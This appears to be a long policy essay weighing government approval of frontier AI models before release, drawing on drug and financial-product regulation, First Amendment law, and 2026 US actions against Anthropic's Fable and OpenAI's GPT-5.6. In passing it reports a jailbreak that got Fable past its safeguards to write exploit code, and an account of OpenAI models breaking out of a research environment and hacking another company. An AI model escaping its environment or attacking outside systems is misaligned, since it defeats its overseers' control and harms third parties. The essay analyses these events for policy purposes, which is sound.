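There is a good reason to leave usefulness out of the test. A frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer has not thought of, so an official could hardly list them, let alone weigh them. Leaving usefulness out also spares regulators the objection that Cochrane pressed hardest, that nobody can reliably tell a valuable trade from a gamble. The drawback is that a dangerous model would pass a safety test if everyone wrongly believed it was safe.

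The FRONTIER Act does consider usefulness, but indirectly. Its auditors would treat a model's safeguards as adequate if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. In the earlier example, a release had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. That release could pass if the model's expected benefits were $5 billion, even though the company could never pay for the disaster. The bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a developer could argue for including its own profits, whereas Omarova would not have let a bank cite its fees as a product's purpose.

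## The case against approving frontier models before deployment

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might require developers to prove advanced AI models safe before release, as drug companies must. The White House soon softened the idea, but several think tanks attacked it anyway. Writers at the Center for Data Innovation, the Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute reject approval on principle. Carpenter and Ezell, by contrast, take no position on whether approval is good policy, even for drugs, but they question whether frontier AI meets the conditions that allow the FDA to do its work.

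### Slower without being safer?

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that approval would delay useful products and stop few criminals. Developers often replace a model within months, while the government takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Other countries would keep releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so criminals could use those instead. Criminals also already break into important systems without advanced AI, because so much software is insecure. Castro prefers repairing the software and giving CAISI more money for voluntary tests.

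The comparison with aircraft exaggerates the likely delay, since Senator Warner's two bills would give officials 21 or 45 days with a model. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay by another opponent, contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that a model often lasts, but most of those years go into discovering and testing the drug, not waiting for a decision. Even a much shorter delay could matter, though, because a four-month review would use up a third of the life of a model that is replaced after a year.

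Castro's point about foreign models repeats a complaint that the futures exchanges made in the 1990s, and Omarova conceded that her scheme might need other countries to join. The problem is worse for AI because downloading a foreign model is easier than moving a trading desk abroad. How much worse it is depends on how far foreign models lag behind American ones. If they are six months behind, holding back an American model gives hospitals up to six months to fix their software.

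His point about insecure software resembles Cochrane's about bank runs. Both think regulators would watch the new product when the danger comes from an old weakness, which for Cochrane was short-term debt. But old software takes years to repair, so delaying a new model's release could be useful in the meantime.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also revives the argument about blame that Truth on the Market used against Posner and Weyl, and cites the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a good drug. Posner and Weyl replied that people can already hedge without the new product. That reply would not help an official who held back a model that reads medical scans or finds security holes better than anything else available. But wrongly approving a model could also do far more harm than wrongly approving most financial contracts.

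Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that officials could meaningfully certify a model as safe, since even developers with full access to their models cannot stop them from stating falsehoods. But the 2026 bills are mostly about catastrophes, and Lyons's own example suggests that tests before release can detect some of the abilities that could cause them. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public because its tests showed that the model could find and exploit security holes across the digital economy. Lyons takes this as evidence that companies will police themselves, but it shows only that one company did.

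### What would officials be approving?

Carpenter and Ezell see no way to define a risky AI model as clearly as the FDA can define a drug. After a model is approved, a customer might make it more dangerous by retraining it or connecting it to software that lets it act on its own. Omarova had the same difficulty with financial contracts that change.

Opponents also argue that a vague definition makes the evidence less useful. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If a thousand companies each run a different altered version of a model, officials may learn little about the other 999 from an accident at one of them.

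Carpenter and Ezell's second doubt is whether anyone can calculate the odds of an AI disaster. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A hazelnut grower can estimate the chance of a June frost from a century of weather records, but nobody has such records for AI disasters. Carpenter and Ezell think the problem may be even worse, because there may be possible disasters that nobody has thought of.

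Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming with the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether a firm would survive a slump. In both, testers mostly try what they have already imagined. The stress tests that regulators ran before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Cochrane and Pielke made similar complaints about judging financial products in advance. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule merely because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

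Finally, AI risks may spread beyond a model's users, because a model can help one user harm millions of people who never chose to use it. Omarova has a similar worry about banks, whose failures hurt outsiders. A country with strict rules also remains exposed to models from countries with lax ones. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

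Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model can still do harm. A thief can copy the model and run it. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

### What would make approval plausible?

Carpenter and Ezell think approval would become more plausible if testers agreed on standard methods and if regulators could see who was training a large model. Regulators may be able to see this, because training takes so much computing power that data centers could notice and report it. It would also help if only a few firms could train such models.

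Regulators would also need many more staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nobody watches AI developers nearly as closely. Even the FDA struggles to follow up after approval. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study the drugs further. This is a concern for proposals to approve AI models provisionally and learn about their dangers later.

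Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with lighter rules and learn from them. In 1906 Congress let officials remove bad drugs from the market but not review them before sale. It added that review in the 1930s and in 1962 required proof that a drug worked. European drug rules began weaker than American ones and grew stricter, so countries do not always compete to have the laxest rules. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning gradually is a poor plan if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

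Some of this has changed since they wrote in 2024. In 2025, California and New York passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose safety information, the kind of lighter rule they had in mind. The Mythos tests suggest that hacking, at least, is becoming measurable, probably because a tester can check whether a model has broken into a system. Testers have no comparable check for whether a model will someday escape human control. The institutions are also still missing. When Khan reviewed OpenAI's plan for federal testing in June 2026, most of what the plan needed to function did not yet exist.

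### Can small firms afford it?

Lyons argues that approval would protect the companies it was meant to restrain, because Anthropic and OpenAI can easily pay for lawyers and tests, while a startup may not be able to. He says economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. He quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities have often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation to limit competition. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) makes a similar point about state privacy laws, which cost small firms more in proportion to their size.

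Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the company tries to design rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The simplest version of the objection fails because a startup below these thresholds would have no review to pay for. The difficulty comes when a startup grows past them. If a review cost $20 million, a firm that released three models a year would pay $60 million, which is 12 percent of revenue for a firm earning $500 million a year. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so the same bill would take less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic would also have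 older models to sell while it waited for approval, whereas the smaller firm might have only one product.

The spending threshold could affect a startup even earlier, because Anthropic's framework would cover a company that spent over $1 billion on research even if it had sold almost nothing. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the $500 million revenue mark. But WIRED's reporter points to Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which have each raised billions of dollars though they earn far less than the leaders. Lawmakers could ease the burden on startups by phasing in the duties or having the government pay for the tests, though neither would shorten the wait for a firm that needed approval.

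Exempting small firms also carries a safety risk, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may eventually be necessary. When it endorsed California's law, Anthropic warned that the state's threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. But a capability threshold would cover any small firm that built a dangerous model, so it could not guarantee small firms an exemption.

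Posner and Weyl thought an agency approving financial products was unlikely to protect established firms, because most new financial products open new markets. That argument is weaker for AI, where a new model usually competes directly with existing ones. The politics are also different. In 1999 the largest American futures exchanges fought to end product approval, partly because it burdened them and not the banks they competed with. In AI, one of the leading developers is asking for something close to an approval requirement.

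Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and Amodei himself says the cost of computing already concentrates power in AI. Requiring approval would probably concentrate it somewhat further. It might also give regulators a reason to favor concentration, since Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best when there are few firms to watch.

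### When is a model speech?

Castro calls AI models information products, closer to publishing than to medicine. American law punishes libel and fraud after publication but does not make authors ask permission first. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that officials would be especially tempted to punish companies they disliked when the product could create expressive content. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, cites China, where an AI registration process turned into a licensing system that now lets the government veto AI products and control what they may output.

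This argument has no real counterpart in the 2012 debate. The closest was Hanson's attempt to show that Posner and Weyl's reasoning was absurd by claiming it would justify banning conversations about elections. A regulator of AI models could actually restrict such conversations by refusing to approve a model until the developer changed how the model answers questions about politics.

Whether the Constitution forbids this kind of licensing depends partly on whether software counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support restricting dangerous models and ask how such a law could survive in court. They begin with the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s needed a government license to publish his encryption program abroad. A federal district court treated the program as speech because researchers use code to explain ideas to each other. But the case set no binding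 precedent, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, since people read and discuss them. They doubt that it protects the trained parameters, a vast set of numbers that instruct a machine and that nobody reads. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules, thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns.

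A model's answers are more likely than its parameters to count as speech, because the people who use the model have rights, even though the model itself has none. Someone who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still expressing herself, and the Constitution also protects her readers' right to receive it. So even if a court decided that the parameters were not speech, a developer might still challenge a licensing law for restricting what its customers can say and read.

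In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites against her beliefs. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, thinks Anthropic could have used this ruling against the Pentagon's demands. If courts agreed, an agency that told a developer to retrain a model might face a claim that it was compelling speech.

### What a licensing law would need

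Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let the *New York Times* publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government would have had to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material.

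Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient towards a licensing system than towards an outright ban. But a licensing system that restricts speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

The burden of proof is the hardest of these to reconcile with approval as its supporters usually describe it. Hassett spoke of models being "proven safe", and Omarova would have the regulator reject any financial product it still had doubts about. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law with that standard would be vulnerable in court. The FRONTIER Act would be safer because it would require the Secretary of Commerce to support an order with evidence. A law that treated a missed deadline as a refusal would also be hard to defend, so the features that would make an AI regulator most cautious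 are the most likely to fail in court.

The government could avoid some of these problems with licensing rules that don't depend on what someone says. Courts are more tolerant of such rules, and the licensing system might not need all four safeguards. Mark and Scher cite *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which an appeals court upheld a rule requiring sellers of automated trading software to register with the CFTC and did not treat the software as protected speech. An AI regulator could similarly argue that it was controlling what a model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than speech.

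That argument is harder to make about a test of whether a model will explain how to build a biological weapon, because the test depends on the content of the answer. The government would then have to show that its rule served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. Mark and Scher think it could. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. But Mark and Scher expect some judges to find the danger of a model escaping human control too speculative. Developers could also object that safety training to remove one kind of answer may change a model's answers on other subjects.

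Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law requiring approval before deployment. The Supreme Court now requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides questions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has that authority over frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, made the same point about mandatory vetting in an interview with Lawfare in May 2026.

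The agency would also need to act quickly. Under the usual procedure, the White House can take 90 days to review a major proposed rule, the public then gets at least 30 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these steps so that its tests don't go out of date. But the comment period lets startups and outside scientists point out that a proposed test is useless or unfair. Without it, they might have to wait until the agency adopted the test and then sue.

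## Government review of frontier models in 2026 and the problem of discretion

By June 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring approval of frontier models before release. That month the US government nevertheless took one developer's newest models off the market with a confidential letter and delayed another's release with a request. These actions are the closest the United States has come to an approval system for frontier models, so they are good evidence on whether officials with that much discretion can treat developers fairly.

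### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

CAISI signed its first agreements to test models, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST, its parent agency, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that are still unreleased. Developers often give testers a version with weakened safeguards or none, so they can see what the model would do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

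The next day Hassett suggested that developers prove models safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The draft executive order that followed was much milder. It set up a voluntary review and ruled out licensing, but some in the industry still objected. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the heads of the leading developers to a signing on May 21 and canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning to pass on a worry that voluntary review would become licensing.

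President Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final version cut this to 30 (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). A standard closing clause in the Federal Register text prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not rely on the 30-day limit or the promise of no licensing.

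### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

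On June 12 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to find flaws in some software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

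The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Sacks says in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. The South Korean outlet Digital Today describes three calls with about six senior officials, in which Amodei argued that the technique was narrow and not a serious threat. If that is right, he knew something about the technique before the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Even on the government's account, Anthropic had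 less than a day to answer evidence it had seen only in part, if at all.

They also disagree about the danger. According to Digital Today, the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged them sufficient. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models the company tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

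Reports differed on whether the letter justified the restrictions. The Reuters reporter Freifeld wrote that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would get the models. Bloomberg reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carried by News Times, that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because the risk he named is the condition that the export rules set for such a letter, and naming it did not explain what Fable could do that other models could not. The public learned what the letter said only because reporters obtained copies. Just Security pointed out that the government had not published the order, its reason or its legal basis.

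### An old power for a new purpose

Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows the Commerce Department to tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs a license for exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers against all foreigners. It also cites three department opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, advising that using software over the internet is not an export.

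The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, with a lot of work, but under the rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

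In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He also confirmed there had been no interagency review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export license applications, but a letter of this kind does not need their agreement.

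Lutnick began easing the controls on June 26. He let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models, along with computing power to test them.

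Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Less than a month earlier, the president had signed an order ruling out mandatory approval. It is also unclear what standard Fable had failed, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

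### A request, a secret framework and a public accord

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial reprieve, but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, so the delay lasted about 12 days. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* includes both Altman's statement and the Axios report. OpenAI was complying with a request, so officials did not need to cite a legal power or give reasons that a court could examine.

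OpenAI presented the delay as a temporary step while the two sides developed a repeatable process for future releases. The June order had given agencies 60 days to design one. They reportedly finished in early August, but the administration declined to publish the framework, and several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Developers still had a good idea of what might happen if they ignored it. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

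On September 29 Trump met the heads of the main AI companies and posted "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits.

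*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump's prediction that the companies would be "policing each other". He called the accord morally binding, while the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, called its commitments voluntary. Signing it therefore took no powers away from the Commerce Department. Outsiders could read the accord but not the framework for the reviews that might decide when a model came out.

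### Three critics with different aims

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. It objects to one person holding that power in secret. It argues that under an unpublished framework, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened, but it complains that outsiders might never find out if one did.

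Sexton, who wants mandatory reviews, worries that favoritism would make approval worthless. Customers want to know that a model passed on the evidence, not because its developer was on good terms with the White House. He asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable, after a similar phone call. He has reason to ask, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic over a defense contract since February and was trying in court to label the company a supply chain risk.

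Londoño opposes approval of any kind but thinks this informal version could be worse than an agency modeled on the FDA. The FDA must base its decisions on specific technical risks, and Congress oversees it. A system set up by law would also have to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. He concludes that developers who don't submit to voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case suggests that developers who do submit may also get into trouble. By its own account, Anthropic took part in government tests, but passing the voluntary review did not protect it when it refused officials' request to withdraw the model.

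The record doesn't show whether the government's treatment of Anthropic was political. The timing of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that it might have been, as does the company's finding that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. But the warnings came from at least six companies, one of them with a large stake in Anthropic's success. The government also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later, and it let Fable return in less than three weeks. If officials acted fairly, they can't prove it, because they never said what standard they had applied. This hurts the government too, since a company that suspects a grudge has less reason to hand over its next model.

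The companies that raised the alarm may also have had their own motives. Bowe suspected the same of exchanges that commented on a rival's contract, but those comments were at least public, so the rival could answer them.

### Would written rules have helped?

Seventeen days before Lutnick's letter, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without an orderly process, the government would respond to an AI threat with whatever the White House could improvise under pressure, and would overreach. They thought a modest, settled procedure would make a harsh one less likely. After the events of June, we can ask what each part of such a procedure might have changed.

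Published criteria would probably have mattered most. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If eight other models could do what Fable did, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, and officials would have struggled to justify a worldwide shutdown. A workable standard also has to be graded. Anthropic thinks no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a rule that removed a model over a single jailbreak would remove all of them.

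Developers are writing these criteria, which is awkward because officials might use them to judge those same developers. The June order, by contrast, uses a classified benchmark. The government could publish the threshold and still keep the questions secret, as a driving examiner does. Keeping the questions secret is sensible, since a company could train its model to do well on a published test, and an attacker could learn from it where defenses are weak.

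Lutnick's restrictions applied "until further notice", whereas under the CFTC's voluntary procedure a request eventually counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond. A similar deadline for reviewing AI models would be hard to meet. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials would have an average of two models under review at any time if each review took 30 days, and six if each took 90. CAISI, with its small budget, would struggle to keep up. An agency that cannot examine every model closely has to choose which ones to examine, and that choice creates an opportunity for favoritism.

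Written reasons would make it easier to expose an official who acted on a grudge, though they would not prevent it. If Lutnick had written that Fable could find a certain kind of flaw, anyone could have checked whether GPT-5.5 found it too. If it did, the government would have had to restrict both models or explain why it treated them differently.

A right to appeal is least useful to the company whose model is restricted. On June 23, a customer challenged the restrictions on Fable in court. The customer, a law technology firm called Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada who used the model. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it and negotiated, which was probably wise. The government lifted the controls a week after the customer sued, much sooner than most lawsuits are resolved, and Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial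 review. Anthropic would also need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. A firm's dependence on officials encourages it to behave well, but it also discourages the firm from complaining when officials behave badly. An appeals process should therefore be open to customers and competitors, who have less to fear from the regulator.

Any power to refuse a model invites pressure, which a good procedure reduces but doesn't remove. Congress could still have good reason to create a veto. In June there was no law on approving AI models, and officials used an export rule written for another purpose. As Londoño observes, an administration that wants to punish a developer needs only a legal tool it can use against the company. A statute that set out when the government could block a model, and barred it from using other laws to do so, might leave officials with less discretion than they had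 in 2026.

### China's written rules

China has had written rules for several years, so it is a good test of how much such rules achieve. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require any company offering the public a service that can influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures refer to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which require a company to register within ten working days *after* launching a service. The regulator then has 30 working days to complete the registration or explain why it will not.

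On paper, China's system for chatbots is ordinary registration, and officials must give reasons. In practice, companies wait for clearance before they open a chatbot to the public, so the James Madison Institute calls the system licensing. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't clear. The staff asked people at other companies what to change, and the process took months.

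China also publishes quite precise criteria. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies must assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another 500 that it should answer. But the first risk the standard lists is content that violates "core socialist values", including anything that might undermine the state. A company that reads the standard knows fairly well what officials want it to censor. Clear criteria protect a developer from surprises, but they cannot keep politics out of a review when the test itself is political. In the United States, free speech law would probably stop officials from writing such a test openly, but it would be harder to prove that they had asked for the same thing in a private call.

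Discretion in China has also worked in the industry's favor. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that Chinese regulators have been deliberately lenient because the government wants its AI companies to grow. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so the system does not generally block new models. But officials can later enforce a rule they have overlooked as a favor, so companies have good reason to please them in ways that no rule requires.

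### Too close to industry, or to the president?

Critics of the CFTC's old approval system worried mainly that officials were too close to the exchanges, with which they settled most matters informally. Political control was a smaller concern, since presidents rarely care about details such as where corn is delivered under a futures contract. They have more reason to care about a frontier model, which answers voters' questions about politics and may be useful in war. There are also few leading developers, and the president knows their chief executives personally.

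Both problems appeared within four months in 2026. In May, a phone call on the industry's behalf stopped an order that would have imposed no requirements on it. In September, the companies signed an accord whose principles, according to Mark Zuckerberg, their own leaders had drafted. Both were successes for the industry, but between them the government shut down one company's main product in an afternoon.

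The usual remedies for these two problems conflict. Congress can keep an agency from becoming too friendly with industry by putting it under closer political supervision, but that makes it easier for a president to use the agency against a critic. An agency independent of the president might spend most of its time with the five or so companies it regulates and come to share their views. Omarova's public council would help with both problems, because outside experts with access to the evidence could object if the agency did a company a favor or acted on a grudge.

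The CFTC's structure also offers some protection, because the law lets one party hold no more than three of its five seats. CAISI has no such structure. It is part of the Commerce Department, and Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, also directs its work. If Congress gave CAISI a veto and changed nothing else, the commerce secretary would in effect hold that veto.

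## Can a review before release predict harm?

In 1974 the futures industry told Congress that it was hard to predict how people would use a new product. If nobody could predict it at all, approval before sale would be little better than choosing at random. The value of a review depends on its predictive validity, which is how well its result forecasts what happens after release. An eye test for pilots has high predictive validity if the people who fail it would have crashed more often than the people who pass. Airlines can't easily check this, because the people who fail don't fly. Similarly, a regulator who blocks a financial product or an AI model can't easily find out whether the decision was right.

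### A hundred models

Suppose developers submit 100 models, and 5 of them would do serious harm after release. The review flags 80 percent of the harmful models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, the results look like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Passed | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The review sorts almost 90 of the 100 models correctly, but it misses one of the five harmful models. Only 4 of the 13.5 models it flags are harmful, about 30 percent, because harmless models are much more common than harmful ones.

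Whether the agency should block a flagged model depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that the model is harmful, H the loss if the agency releases a harmful model, and B the benefit that the public forgoes if it blocks a harmless one. Releasing the model costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. So the agency should block the model when

pH > (1 − p)B.

Among flagged models, there are 9.5 harmless ones for every 4 harmful ones, so H must be more than 9.5/4, or about 2.4, times B to justify refusing one. Among models that pass, there are 85.5 harmless ones for each harmful one, so H would have to be more than 85.5 times B to justify refusing one.

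The review therefore changes the decision only if H is between 2.4 and 85.5 times B. Below that range, the agency should release even the models that the review flags. Above it, the agency should block even the models that pass. Without a test, the agency would switch from releasing every model to blocking every model when H reached 95/5, or 19, times B. The range extends further on both sides of 19 when the test is better, and there is no range if the test has no predictive validity.

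Disasters are probably much rarer than 5 in 100. If only one model in 1,000 is harmful, the same review flags about 125 harmless models for every harmful one, so the agency should block a flagged model only if H is at least about 125 times B. H can be that large. With a possible loss of $2 trillion and a benefit of $5 billion, H is 400 times B. An agency with this test should then block the models it flags, while an agency without a test should release every model, because blocking them all is justified only if H is more than 999 times B.

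In these calculations, a refusal is final. If the developer can fix the model and apply again, B is only the loss caused by the delay, and the agency can justify blocking more readily.

The figures of 80 and 10 percent are invented, and a real agency would struggle to measure its own rates. To learn how many of its refusals were mistakes, it would have to allow the release of the models it had refused. It would also have very few harmful models to learn from. If there were only five, a test that catches half of all harmful models on average would still have an almost 20 percent chance of catching at least four of them by luck.

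### Options and swaps in hindsight

One way to judge a test is to apply it to products that were sold without having to pass it. Posner and Weyl did this with share options and interest rate swaps. The agency they proposed would probably have refused both when they were new, though Posner and Weyl would leave them on the market today.

The case against the new share option starts from the fact that shareholders who fear a fall in the price can sell their shares and buy government bonds. An option adds a way to profit or lose from how much the price swings, and hardly anyone except existing options traders faces that risk. Few buyers therefore count as hedgers under the test. But there is plenty of other demand, because companies used options to pay executives less visibly, investors used them to lower their taxes, and banks used them to take risks without setting aside the usual capital.

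Each of these objections later weakened. Economists worked out how to calculate an option's value from the share's volatility, which left traders with less to disagree about. Tax officials and bank regulators closed the loopholes, and companies came to rely less on options for executive pay. Posner and Weyl describe a similar history for swaps, which investors first used to get around currency controls and capital rules.

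The two cases show that a forecast can be right about a product's first few years and still be a poor guide to its effects over its whole life. Posner and Weyl asked their agency only for a short- to medium-term forecast, so the refusals might have been correct by that standard. But a refusal could have prevented the later improvement. Regulators learned which loopholes to close partly by watching people use them, and trading every day gave traders good reason to refine their formulas. Nobody has weighed the early harm against the later benefit, so it is impossible to say whether refusing options would have been a mistake overall.

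The cases are also weak evidence that the test works, because no official made these judgments when the products were new, and Posner and Weyl knew how each product had turned out. A fair trial would have them judge products without knowing the outcomes.

The verdict on interest rate swaps looks doubtful even without hindsight. Posner and Weyl argue that an investor can hedge just as easily by selling one bond and buying another. That is true of someone who owns bonds, but a company with a variable-rate bank loan has no bond to sell. Without a swap, it would have to repay the loan and borrow again to get a fixed rate. Officials who followed Posner and Weyl's reasoning would therefore have counted too few hedgers.

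### Contracts that nobody trades

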